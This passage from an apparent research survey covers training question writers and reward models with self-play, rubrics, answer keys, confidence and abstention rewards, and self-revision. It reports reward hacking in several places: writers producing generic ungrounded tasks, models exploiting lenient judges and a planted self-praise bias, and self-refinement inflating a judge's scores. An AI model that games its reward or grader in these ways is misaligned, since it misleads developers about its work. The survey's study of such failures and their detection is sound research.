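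The researchers also measured the share of a question's words that appear on the paper's first page, though they had not used this measure in the reward. A high share could mean that the model hadn't used the rest of the paper. The share fell from 26.7% to 21.4%. The researchers present this as the lowest figure, although o3's was 16.8%. Human reviewers' questions were by far the best but had a share of 28.2%, so the measure is of little use as an independent check on quality.

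The two experiments suggest a rough rule that examples help when a model can copy the desired behavior from their wording. A model can learn to keep the answer out of a message by copying how teachers word theirs. But to find a weakness in a paper, it has to understand that paper, and reviewers' questions about other papers don't supply that understanding.

### Question writers that train against a solver

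Säuberli and Clematide's proposal requires a reader who answers without the text. Several recent systems include such a reader, though for a different purpose. In *self-play*, one model writes questions, another tries to solve them, and each one's results help train the other. Often both start as copies of the same model, or are the same model with two prompts. The developers use the questions mainly to train a better solver.

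*CasePlay* (2026) applies this to medicine. The question writer sees a published case report and writes a multiple-choice question about it. The solver must answer without the report, which gives an accuracy $a$ over several attempts, and the writer receives

$$r = 1 - 2\,|a - 0.5|$$

The reward is highest when the solver is right half the time, because the solver trains with GRPO, which gets little training signal from questions that the solver always or never solves.

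The solver's accuracy here comes close to measuring guessability, but the reward has a different target. The four invented reading questions from the start of this section would receive 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, so the reward hardly separates the guessable question from the sound ones and doesn't penalise the broken one more than the others. A question that readers could guess half the time would receive the maximum reward of 1.

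That is intentional. *SPICE* (2025), an earlier system of this kind, prompts the writer for questions that are challenging but solvable *without* the source document. A medical question should include the patient's symptoms and test knowledge that a doctor ought to have, whereas a reading-comprehension question should be impossible to answer without the text. *WIST* (2026), which draws its documents from the web, also gives the highest reward at 50% accuracy and penalises questions with invalid answers.

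Medium difficulty was a poor guide to question quality. CasePlay examined SPICE's medical questions that the solver got right exactly half the time. By its rubric, 31.3% of these scored 0.6 or less out of 1, because they were badly constructed or needed only shallow reasoning. Training a solver on a random selection of the medium-difficulty questions raised its average on seven benchmarks from 63.1% to 63.5%, while training on the better ones raised it to 64.3%.

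The researchers therefore added three quality scores to the writer's reward: how many clinical clues a question combines, how much reasoning it takes, and how plausible its options are. The complete system reached 66.2%, compared with 64.3% without these scores. Giving them too much weight produced complicated questions that suited the solver less well. The writer also tended to ask about the most obvious finding, and 64.5% of its questions concerned the diagnosis until the researchers assigned each question a different topic from the report.

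The solver supplied the quality scores. Their average correlated at 0.71 with scores from DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, and agreement was weakest on the plausibility of the options, at 0.63. The benchmarks independently test the solver, which is what the developers cared about, but they don't measure how many questions are still flawed.

Other systems show what can happen when the reward depends on difficulty alone. In the basic version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), the writer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score. An impossible request would earn the highest reward, so the prompt has to rule out impossible tasks. *SCOPE* (2026) reports that, without quality checks, the writer exploited the reward by producing generic tasks unrelated to the document. A judge prevented this by rejecting any task that wasn't grounded in the document or didn't clearly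 identify its subject.

A reward for disagreement among the solver's answers has a similar weakness, because an ambiguous problem can split the answers as well as a hard one and earn the full reward. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gave the writer only a topic, such as algebra, with no source text or answer key. The solver's most common answer counted as correct, and the writer earned a reward of 1 if some but not all of the answers agreed. The solver still improved from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. A control that rewarded only the format of the answers reached 83% and 55%, so most of the gain on equations did not depend on solving the questions correctly.

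### Nobody has yet trained on text informativity

No published study appears to have trained a question writer on text informativity itself. The closest is *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains a question writer and a solver to find information with a search engine. The writer earns a reward when the solver fails, but only if a model given the pages the writer retrieved can produce the intended answer. A rewarded question is therefore answerable with those pages and hard without them, which is roughly what text informativity measures.

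But the solver in this system can run its own searches, so it may fail a question because the evidence is hard to find. That kind of difficulty wouldn't make the answer to a reading question harder to guess. The researchers also wanted a better search agent, so their results don't show whether people would find the questions useful as a test.

The validity check is still worth reusing. If only questions that can be answered with the text earned a reward, and the size of that reward depended only on how easily they could be guessed without it, a writer could no longer gain by making a valid but easily guessed question clearer. The reward should be highest when readers without the text answer at chance level, not when they are right half the time.

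Säuberli and Clematide found that GPT-4's advantage over human readers made little difference to text informativity, because the subtraction largely cancelled it out. A developer whose reward depends on guessability alone would lose this correction. With a guesser that knows more than the intended readers, the reward will penalise questions that those readers couldn't guess.

Tomikawa and Uto's set-up suggests a partial solution. Their 77 answering models vary in ability, and a developer could train similar models to answer without the passage, then keep those whose guesses best match people's. With 77 independent guessers and a true guessability of 0.25, the estimate for one question would typically be off by about 0.05. The real error would be larger, because the 77 models are variations on ten and would often make the same mistakes. Calculating the estimate for every question during training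 would still take little compute, and people could then test a sample of the finished questions with and without the passage.

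## Experiments that train on rubrics and checkable answers

Most faults are harder to measure than guessability, which one can measure by counting how often people guess right. For most tasks, developers who want a more definite signal than a judgment of which response is better write a rubric. When a question has one right answer, they use an answer key. A judge can misread a rubric, the rubric can leave something out, and an answer key gives a lucky guess the same reward as a solved problem.

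### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that an output meets. Some criteria describe things the output should avoid, and these have negative weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. An output earns the points for a negative criterion when the judge finds that the criterion does not hold.

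Suppose a rubric for reading-comprehension questions has four criteria: the question concerns the text (weight 3), it has exactly one correct option (4), its wording is clear (1), and readers could answer it from general knowledge (−2). A question earns 2 points if it does not meet the last criterion. If two questions both meet the first two criteria, a clear but guessable one gets 8 of the 10 points, or 0.8, while an awkwardly worded one that nobody can guess gets 9, or 0.9, so training favours the awkward question.

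If the judge fails to notice that the first question is guessable, that question scores 1.0 and overtakes the second. The same reversal happens if the rubric's author never thought of guessability, because the last criterion is then missing and the questions score 8 out of 8 and 7 out of 8. Training favours the guessable question in both cases, but a better judge would correct the scores only in the first case.

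### When the judge gives credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for both failures in real training runs. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another a stronger, more expensive one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the outputs against the same rubrics but was not used in training.

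Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge counted as met but had not at the previous check, and calculated the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

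The share could rise without the model getting worse, because once a model has made the improvements it can make, mistakes account for a larger share of the new credits even if their number stays the same. But with the weak judge, the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, did fall. It rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while the scores given by the training judge kept improving. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with reward models. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Under the weak judge, rejected credits grew in the same way even for larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

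The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 rejected credits and sorted the explanations into three groups. In 36% of cases, the judge had given credit when the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it had credited a statement that was not in the answer, or a claim without the reason or contrast the criterion required. In the rest, it had credited something merely related to what the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

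On a separate, fixed set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the weak judge scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with the experts in medicine and 75 in science, while the strong judge scored 80 in both. Despite this small gap, the two judges led to very different results in training, where the model had thousands of chances to find the weak judge's mistakes. The strong judge also agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so it may have been right about some of the credits the panel rejected.

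Regular checks by three leading models are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric the way it writes with it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. A developer could stop training there without consulting a panel. However, because the measure depends on the rubric, it can't detect a fault that the rubric omits.

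### When the rubric leaves something out

The strong judge's medical run had that second problem. A panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it didn't. Judge error can't explain the reversal, because the panel favoured the trained model even when it applied the rubrics itself.

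The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows the average change in these ratings from the original model to the trained one, on prompts like those used in training and on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Prompts like the training ones | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
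| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and under 9% to things it should avoid, such as false statements. Listing facts that belong in an answer is easy, but foreseeing every way it could be wrong or tedious is much harder. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria for what to include to meeting 42.5%, but it met slightly fewer of the criteria for what to avoid. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

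Longer answers contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims overall. When the model met more of the criteria about what to include, its number of false claims tended to rise, but the proportion of its claims that were false did not. The number still matters for patients, who may act on a false claim.

The 78.4% figure should be read with care because the judges without rubrics still had criteria. They were given five qualities to consider, including conciseness, and were told to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The comparison is therefore between two sets of criteria, and the set given to these judges named the trained model's faults. The result was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the judges without rubrics preferred the original model in about 57% of the cases with a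 clear winner.

Overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one. The decline was 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Mahmoud and colleagues did not add the missing criteria and train again, so they haven't shown that a fuller rubric would have prevented the remaining decline. They also ran each setting only once.

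### Planting a known bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows in advance which of the judge's quirks the model will exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore built CHERRL, a test environment where they chose the quirk themselves. One judge scores each output against its rubric. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the output has a planted feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for itself, or a particular layout. This bonus is large, since a rubric score above 0.5 counted as success.

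They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each of the four biases on two sets of prompts, one medical and one about following instructions. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. It started exploiting the blessing phrases after 68 steps on the medical prompts, but took 460 and 478 steps to start exploiting self-praise on the two sets.

The covariance condition helps explain the delay. Early in training, the odds that a successful answer contained self-praise were a little over half the odds for an unsuccessful one, so the rubric score discouraged the self-praise that the bonus rewarded. The rubric score offset the bonus less for the other biases, and exploitation generally began earlier where the planted feature was more common among good answers. The researchers suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the model almost never produced the feature,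 so training would have had little to reward.

Exploiting a planted bias undid most or all of the benefit of training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored only 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise, and 43.2 and 44.4 with the other two biases that it exploited on medical prompts. A general test could easily have missed this loss. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a model judges chat answers, the instruction-following model that had learned self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training.

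The researchers built an AI agent to estimate from the training logs when exploitation began. It read the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores, but didn't know which bias the researchers had planted. Its estimate was within 16 steps of the start in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the other. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

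### Making a rubric harder to exploit

One remedy is to vary which criteria count during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random subset of each prompt's criteria, about 30% or 50%, at each training step. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. If a model has learned to open every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised", the summary raises its score only in the steps that keep that criterion.

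The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade the models' answers on two benchmarks not used in training. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest model.

| Criteria ignored at each step | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
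|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria ignored. The peak scores hardly differed. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would give a model that scores 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Occasional checks by a better judge therefore help more than dropout, although a developer can use both.

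Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because ignoring one leaves the other rewarding the same trick. Yang and colleagues found that ignoring similar criteria together improved results further. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's answers, scored slightly worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. The researchers suggest that the extra weight concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

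Random omission can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing criteria before training by having a language model write a bad answer that meets every criterion in the rubric. In one of their examples, a rubric that checks only the capital gives full marks to an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but adds that it is in Asia. A separate judge confirms that the flaw is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs up to seven times.

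On nine collections of answer pairs with known preferences, the revised rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model had written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. The revised rubrics were hardly longer, so the gain came mainly from sharper criteria. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing out a bad answer.

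The researchers then trained three models with GRPO on 2,000 prompts from real users. Their rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, but the gains varied widely. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a reference model's, training on their rubrics raised the smallest model's length-adjusted win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, while training on the one-go rubrics raised it to 18.2%. The newest model's win rate rose from 40.0% to 42.4% with their rubrics and to 41.7% with the one-go rubrics.

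These are overall preferences according to GPT-4.1, and a smaller version of that model supplied the training scores. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call the evidence for less reward hacking indirect, which is fair because they did not count any particular fault before and after training. A developer could still use the procedure to target a specific fault. For guessable questions, they could write one that gets full marks, then revise the rubric until that question no longer gets them.

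### Rewards for lucky guesses

An answer key avoids most arguments about what a criterion means, but it checks only the final answer. Suppose a model can solve 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. It guesses right on a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is another 20% of the set. It therefore earns the reward on 40% of the questions, and half of those rewards are for lucky guesses.

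GRPO rewards a correct answer equally whether the model reached it by sound reasoning or a lucky guess, so guessing correctly also reinforces any faulty reasoning that came before it. The effects of random luck should roughly average out over many questions, but training will reinforce a shortcut that beats chance, such as ruling out implausible options.

Some developers respond by removing the multiple-choice options and asking for a written answer. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) kept the options and studied what makes them good for training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B on versions of MMLU-Pro with two to ten options per question.

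Matching the number of options in the training questions to the number in the test questions mattered most, and adding more options did not always help. On a ten-option test, Llama scored 58.6% after training with ten options and 52.4% after training with two. Much of that difference seems to come from getting used to the format, because the score rose to 56.1% when Llama itself wrote eight extra options for each two-option training question.

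The quality of the wrong options made a clear difference even with only two options, where a random guess is right half the time. The researchers kept the correct option and one distractor, which they selected by how often the model chose it. After training with the distractor chosen least often, Llama scored 49.4% on the ten-option test and Qwen2 scored 39.9%. With a random distractor, they scored 52.4% and 46.7%, and with the one chosen most often, 53.2% and 47.0%. Most of the benefit came from avoiding weak distractors, since using the strongest one instead of a random one added less than a point. With weak distractors, the models soon got many questions right on every attempt, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from, and they wrote less reasoning.

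Guo and colleagues used this finding to improve a set of medical exam questions. Over seven rounds, a language model wrote new distractors to replace the ones least effective at misleading the model being trained. The process needs a check that the listed answer is still the only correct one, because a very convincing distractor may also be correct. For 222 of 5,000 questions, the model writing distractors at least once proposed an option equivalent to the correct answer, such as "thiamine" where the answer was vitamin B1. A filter removed these.

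In a sample of 200 pairs of responses, the share that earned a reward despite faulty reasoning fell from 26% to 11%. Compared with ordinary training on the original questions, the new method raised average accuracy on five medical tests from 40.9% to 42.6% for Qwen2 and from 49.5% to 51.9% for Llama. These gains of 1.7 and 2.5 points are smaller than the headline gains of about 3.2, which compare the new method with no training at all. Removing more than half of the rewards for faulty reasoning improved accuracy only modestly, so those rewards were probably not the main limit on these models' accuracy.

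### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

An answer key usually gives a model no credit for saying it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

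Their argument assumes that a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average. Guessing therefore scores better than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero, even if it is only 1 in 365.

Developers compete on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but its instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing false statements. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few special tests for false statements won't help much while the main tests reward guessing. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search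 fails.

They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. If $t$ is 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 by answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. Some human exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

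A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI, where most of the authors work, stresses in its summary of the paper that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

The arithmetic shows what an ideal test-taker would do, which training may not produce. It concerns benchmarks, but it also applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses the same right-or-wrong score. *KARL* (2026) reports that in such training, the share of questions the model declined to answer fell to almost zero early on, while accuracy rose steadily. The reward worked as designed, but it gave no credit for declining to answer, so training removed that useful behaviour.

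### Paying for "I don't know"

One correction is to give a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. In the *KARL* experiments, this led the model to start declining far too often early in training. Its accuracy fell, and it did not recover.

A model that gets 40% of questions right and 60% wrong averages a reward of −0.2, while one that always declines averages 0, so declining is the quickest way to improve. If a group of eight attempts at a hard question contains seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", GRPO gives the "I don't know" an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4. The researchers found that groups like this, with no right answers, dominated what the model learned about declining. Because the same weights handle every question, the model can also start declining questions that it could have learned to answer.

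When the model declines to answer in all eight attempts, every attempt gets the same score, so the reward no longer pushes it towards answering. According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), the KL penalty that normally pulls a model back towards its starting point can fail as well. The paper presents this as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' programme, because a scoring rule that is ideal for a finished model can still be a bad reward for one that is learning. Collapse isn't certain, since the paper also cites successful training with three reward levels.

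Some researchers vary the reward for declining to answer depending on the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for agents that search for information. It estimates the model's chance of success on each question, $p$, and sets the basic reward for declining at $1-p$, so the reward is higher when the model is less likely to succeed. A second term lowers the reward if the model declines too often overall and raises it if the model declines too rarely.

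Even when training stays stable, reducing wrong answers can lower accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for declining to answer and found that it controlled this tradeoff. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. The right setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which is greater for a prescription than for a pub quiz.

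### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of declining to answer, a model can answer and state its confidence. Ordinary training with a right-or-wrong reward makes that stated confidence less reliable. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO training with this kind of reward raised the average confidence of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made it more overconfident in its wrong answers.

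Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misjudged confidence. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence that the model states, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the *Brier score*, which forecasters have long used to grade predictions. A confident wrong answer ($q = 0.9$) earns −0.81, and a hesitant wrong answer ($q = 0.1$) earns −0.01. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states confidence $p$, and it then equals $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

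Some penalties lack that property. If the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an answer with an even chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples to create uncertainty. The table shows average accuracy and *calibration error*, the typical gap between stated confidence and how often answers at that confidence are right. The last two columns cover six other question sets.

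| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward nearly eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. A separate model trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right had almost as little calibration error, at 0.07, but this approach requires running two large models. On the other question sets, the new reward roughly halved the calibration error left by ordinary training, to 0.21, which is still large.

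The effect on accuracy depends on how the model is trained. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues also tried a version that first imitated written analyses of uncertainty by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly, possibly because the imitation stage made it forget things. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing calibration methods lowered the accuracy of its Qwen3 model, so Damani and colleagues' method may not improve calibration with almost no loss of accuracy in every model.

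*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence can also be unstable, since the model may give different figures with answers that mean the same thing. Its method instead rewards right answers for agreeing with each other and wrong answers for disagreeing, so that a user can judge confidence by asking several times and seeing how often the answers agree.

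A well-calibrated model can still give wrong answers. Damani and colleagues' model answers every question, so someone has to decide what confidence is too low to act on. A model that is right 62% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 62% confidence every time, but those scores wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues' model does modestly better. Given one right and one wrong answer from HotpotQA, it assigns the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A cut-off would therefore let through a fair number of wrong answers and hold back a fair number of right ones.

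## Critique, revision and filtering without retraining

Developers can use feedback on finished outputs without changing the model's weights. They can withhold an answer when the model states low confidence in it, have a model criticise an output and revise it, generate several outputs and keep the best, or discard every output that fails a test. These methods are attractive because prompting alone often isn't enough. For example, GPT-4.1 mini kept writing easy questions whatever difficulty its prompt requested. But the methods work only if the critique, score or test can detect the fault.

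### A model that revises its own exam questions

Yao, Parashar and colleagues (2024), in *MCQG-SRefine*, had GPT-4 turn descriptions of real patients into questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 first wrote a short case, a question about it, the correct answer and several wrong options. It then repeated three steps:

1. It answered the question and explained its reasoning.
2. It scored the case, question, correct answer, wrong options and reasoning on 30 criteria in total, with a comment on each.
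3. It rewrote the question to address the comments.

The loop stopped when the total score passed 90% of the maximum, or after four rounds. About 80% of questions went through all four, and the researchers kept the version with the highest score.

Two medical students blindly compared the revised questions with ones GPT-4 had written without the loop, and a physician helped settle disagreements. They preferred the revised question in 72.5% of pairs and the unrevised one in 17.5%, with 10% ties. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably only 40 pairs, but a split of 29 to 7 is unlikely to be chance. When experts chose the topics, the share of questions rated easy fell from 70% without the loop to 15% with it.

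GPT-4's unrevised questions often stated the answer in the case, and some of the improvement came from replacing it with symptoms that only hinted at the diagnosis. But Yao and colleagues did not test whether anyone could pick the right option without reading the case, so we don't know whether revision made the answers harder to guess. GPT-4 did judge the questions on "prevention of guesswork", one of the 30 criteria, but it had already seen the source and the answer, as had Säuberli and Clematide's annotators.

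The researchers also wanted GPT-4's scores to replace the experts' judgements. With all 30 criteria, the scores agreed with the experts only a little more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.226). They then searched for the combination of criteria whose scores best matched the experts' judgements and settled on ten, which raised kappa to 0.539. Because they used those same judgements to choose the criteria, agreement on new questions would probably be lower.

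Prevention of guesswork is not among the ten. Either GPT-4 judged it badly or the experts' preferences didn't depend on it much, so the final judge is a poor tool for reducing guessability.

GPT-4's own scores were also a poor guide to progress. The average score for questions on the experts' topics was 0.903 in the first round and 0.901 in the fourth, and the first version scored highest 30% of the time. Meanwhile, the questions shrank from about 200 words to 84, which the experts liked because real exam questions are concise.

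### Higher scores for worse essays

A revision loop can produce reward hacking even though no weights change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge for 23 college application essays over five rounds of feedback and rewriting. The judge's scores rose well above the human readers' scores, which fell in the last round. The human readers saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation.

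When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the preceding conversation, its scores stayed close to human scores, so the inflation came from judging inside the revision loop. The inflation also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge could see different numbers of earlier drafts. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and newer models may do better, but using a judge that hasn't seen the earlier drafts is a simple precaution.

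### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Self-critique works only if the model can tell which of its answers are wrong. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on this kind of help.

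Another apparent success of revision was due to a weak first prompt. In earlier work, revision raised scores on a constrained writing task from 44 to 67, but the revision prompt explained the task better than the original prompt did. When the original prompt included the full instructions, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. Before adding a critique step, it is therefore worth trying to put its criteria in the original prompt.

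Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that explains why revision can hurt good models. If $A$ is the model's initial accuracy, $R$ is the share of wrong answers that it fixes, and $H$ is the share of right answers that it spoils, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1 - A)\,R - A\,H$$

Two of Zhang's results show how much initial accuracy matters. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 70B fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because 89% of its answers were already right. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B also fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because only 17% of its answers had been right initially.

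Zhang tested 29 open models. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference.

Revision works better when a model can check an answer directly. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on these puzzles from 76% to 94% without making any right answers wrong. On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained about one point on those questions, from 84% to 85%.

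Models are much better at fixing faults that someone points out. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 difficult problems, each with a checklist of about ten criteria. A response passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met every criterion. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro passed.

| Information given for revision | First response | Fifth response |
|---|---|---|
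| None | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| The full checklist | 29.5% | 75.8% |
| The criteria that the last response failed | 29.5% | 94.7% |

GPT-5 improved only from 27.5% to 29.1% without help. When models were shown half of the checklist, they fixed the faults it covered but still struggled with the rest, so the main obstacle was finding the faults. The scores in the last two rows are slightly inflated because the model could see the criteria used to grade it.

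Revision makes some answers worse even when the model has criteria to follow. *CriticGen* (2026) reports that the CriticGen model, which was trained to evaluate and revise answers, improved 73% of answers on the criterion in question and made 7% worse. An older 7-billion-parameter Mistral model made 27% worse.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, reports that almost every new system it covers bases its critique on an outside signal, such as the result of running code or looking something up. Most of the models in these self-correction studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest current models may find more of their own mistakes than the tested models did.

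### Choosing among several outputs

Instead of revising an output, a developer can generate several and choose one. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 got 76.7% of school mathematics problems right with one answer and 88.2% when they took the most common of nine answers. When copies of the model debated their answers, also with nine responses in total, accuracy was only 83.0%.

Voting only works when answers can match, and two newly written exam questions rarely do, so the developer needs to score each draft instead. Choosing drafts by a score unrelated to guessability would leave the share of guessable questions unchanged, as it would in training.

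### A tester that can't see the source

To detect questions that can be guessed, the outside signal can come from a model that tries to answer them without the source. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *OmniReasoner* while preparing data to train a model that answers questions about long videos with sound. A language model first turned existing questions and answers into four-option questions, with instructions to keep the options similar in length and structure. A second model, given only the question and options, tried to answer, stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and named any clue it had used, such as option length, common knowledge or a hint in the wording. The researchers discarded questions that it solved with high confidence. They don't report how many they discarded or how much the filter helped.

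The tester must not see the source, because otherwise a correct answer is ambiguous. If a model answers correctly after seeing the video, it may have used the video, or the options may have given the answer away. Without the video, it can answer correctly only through prior knowledge, clues or luck.

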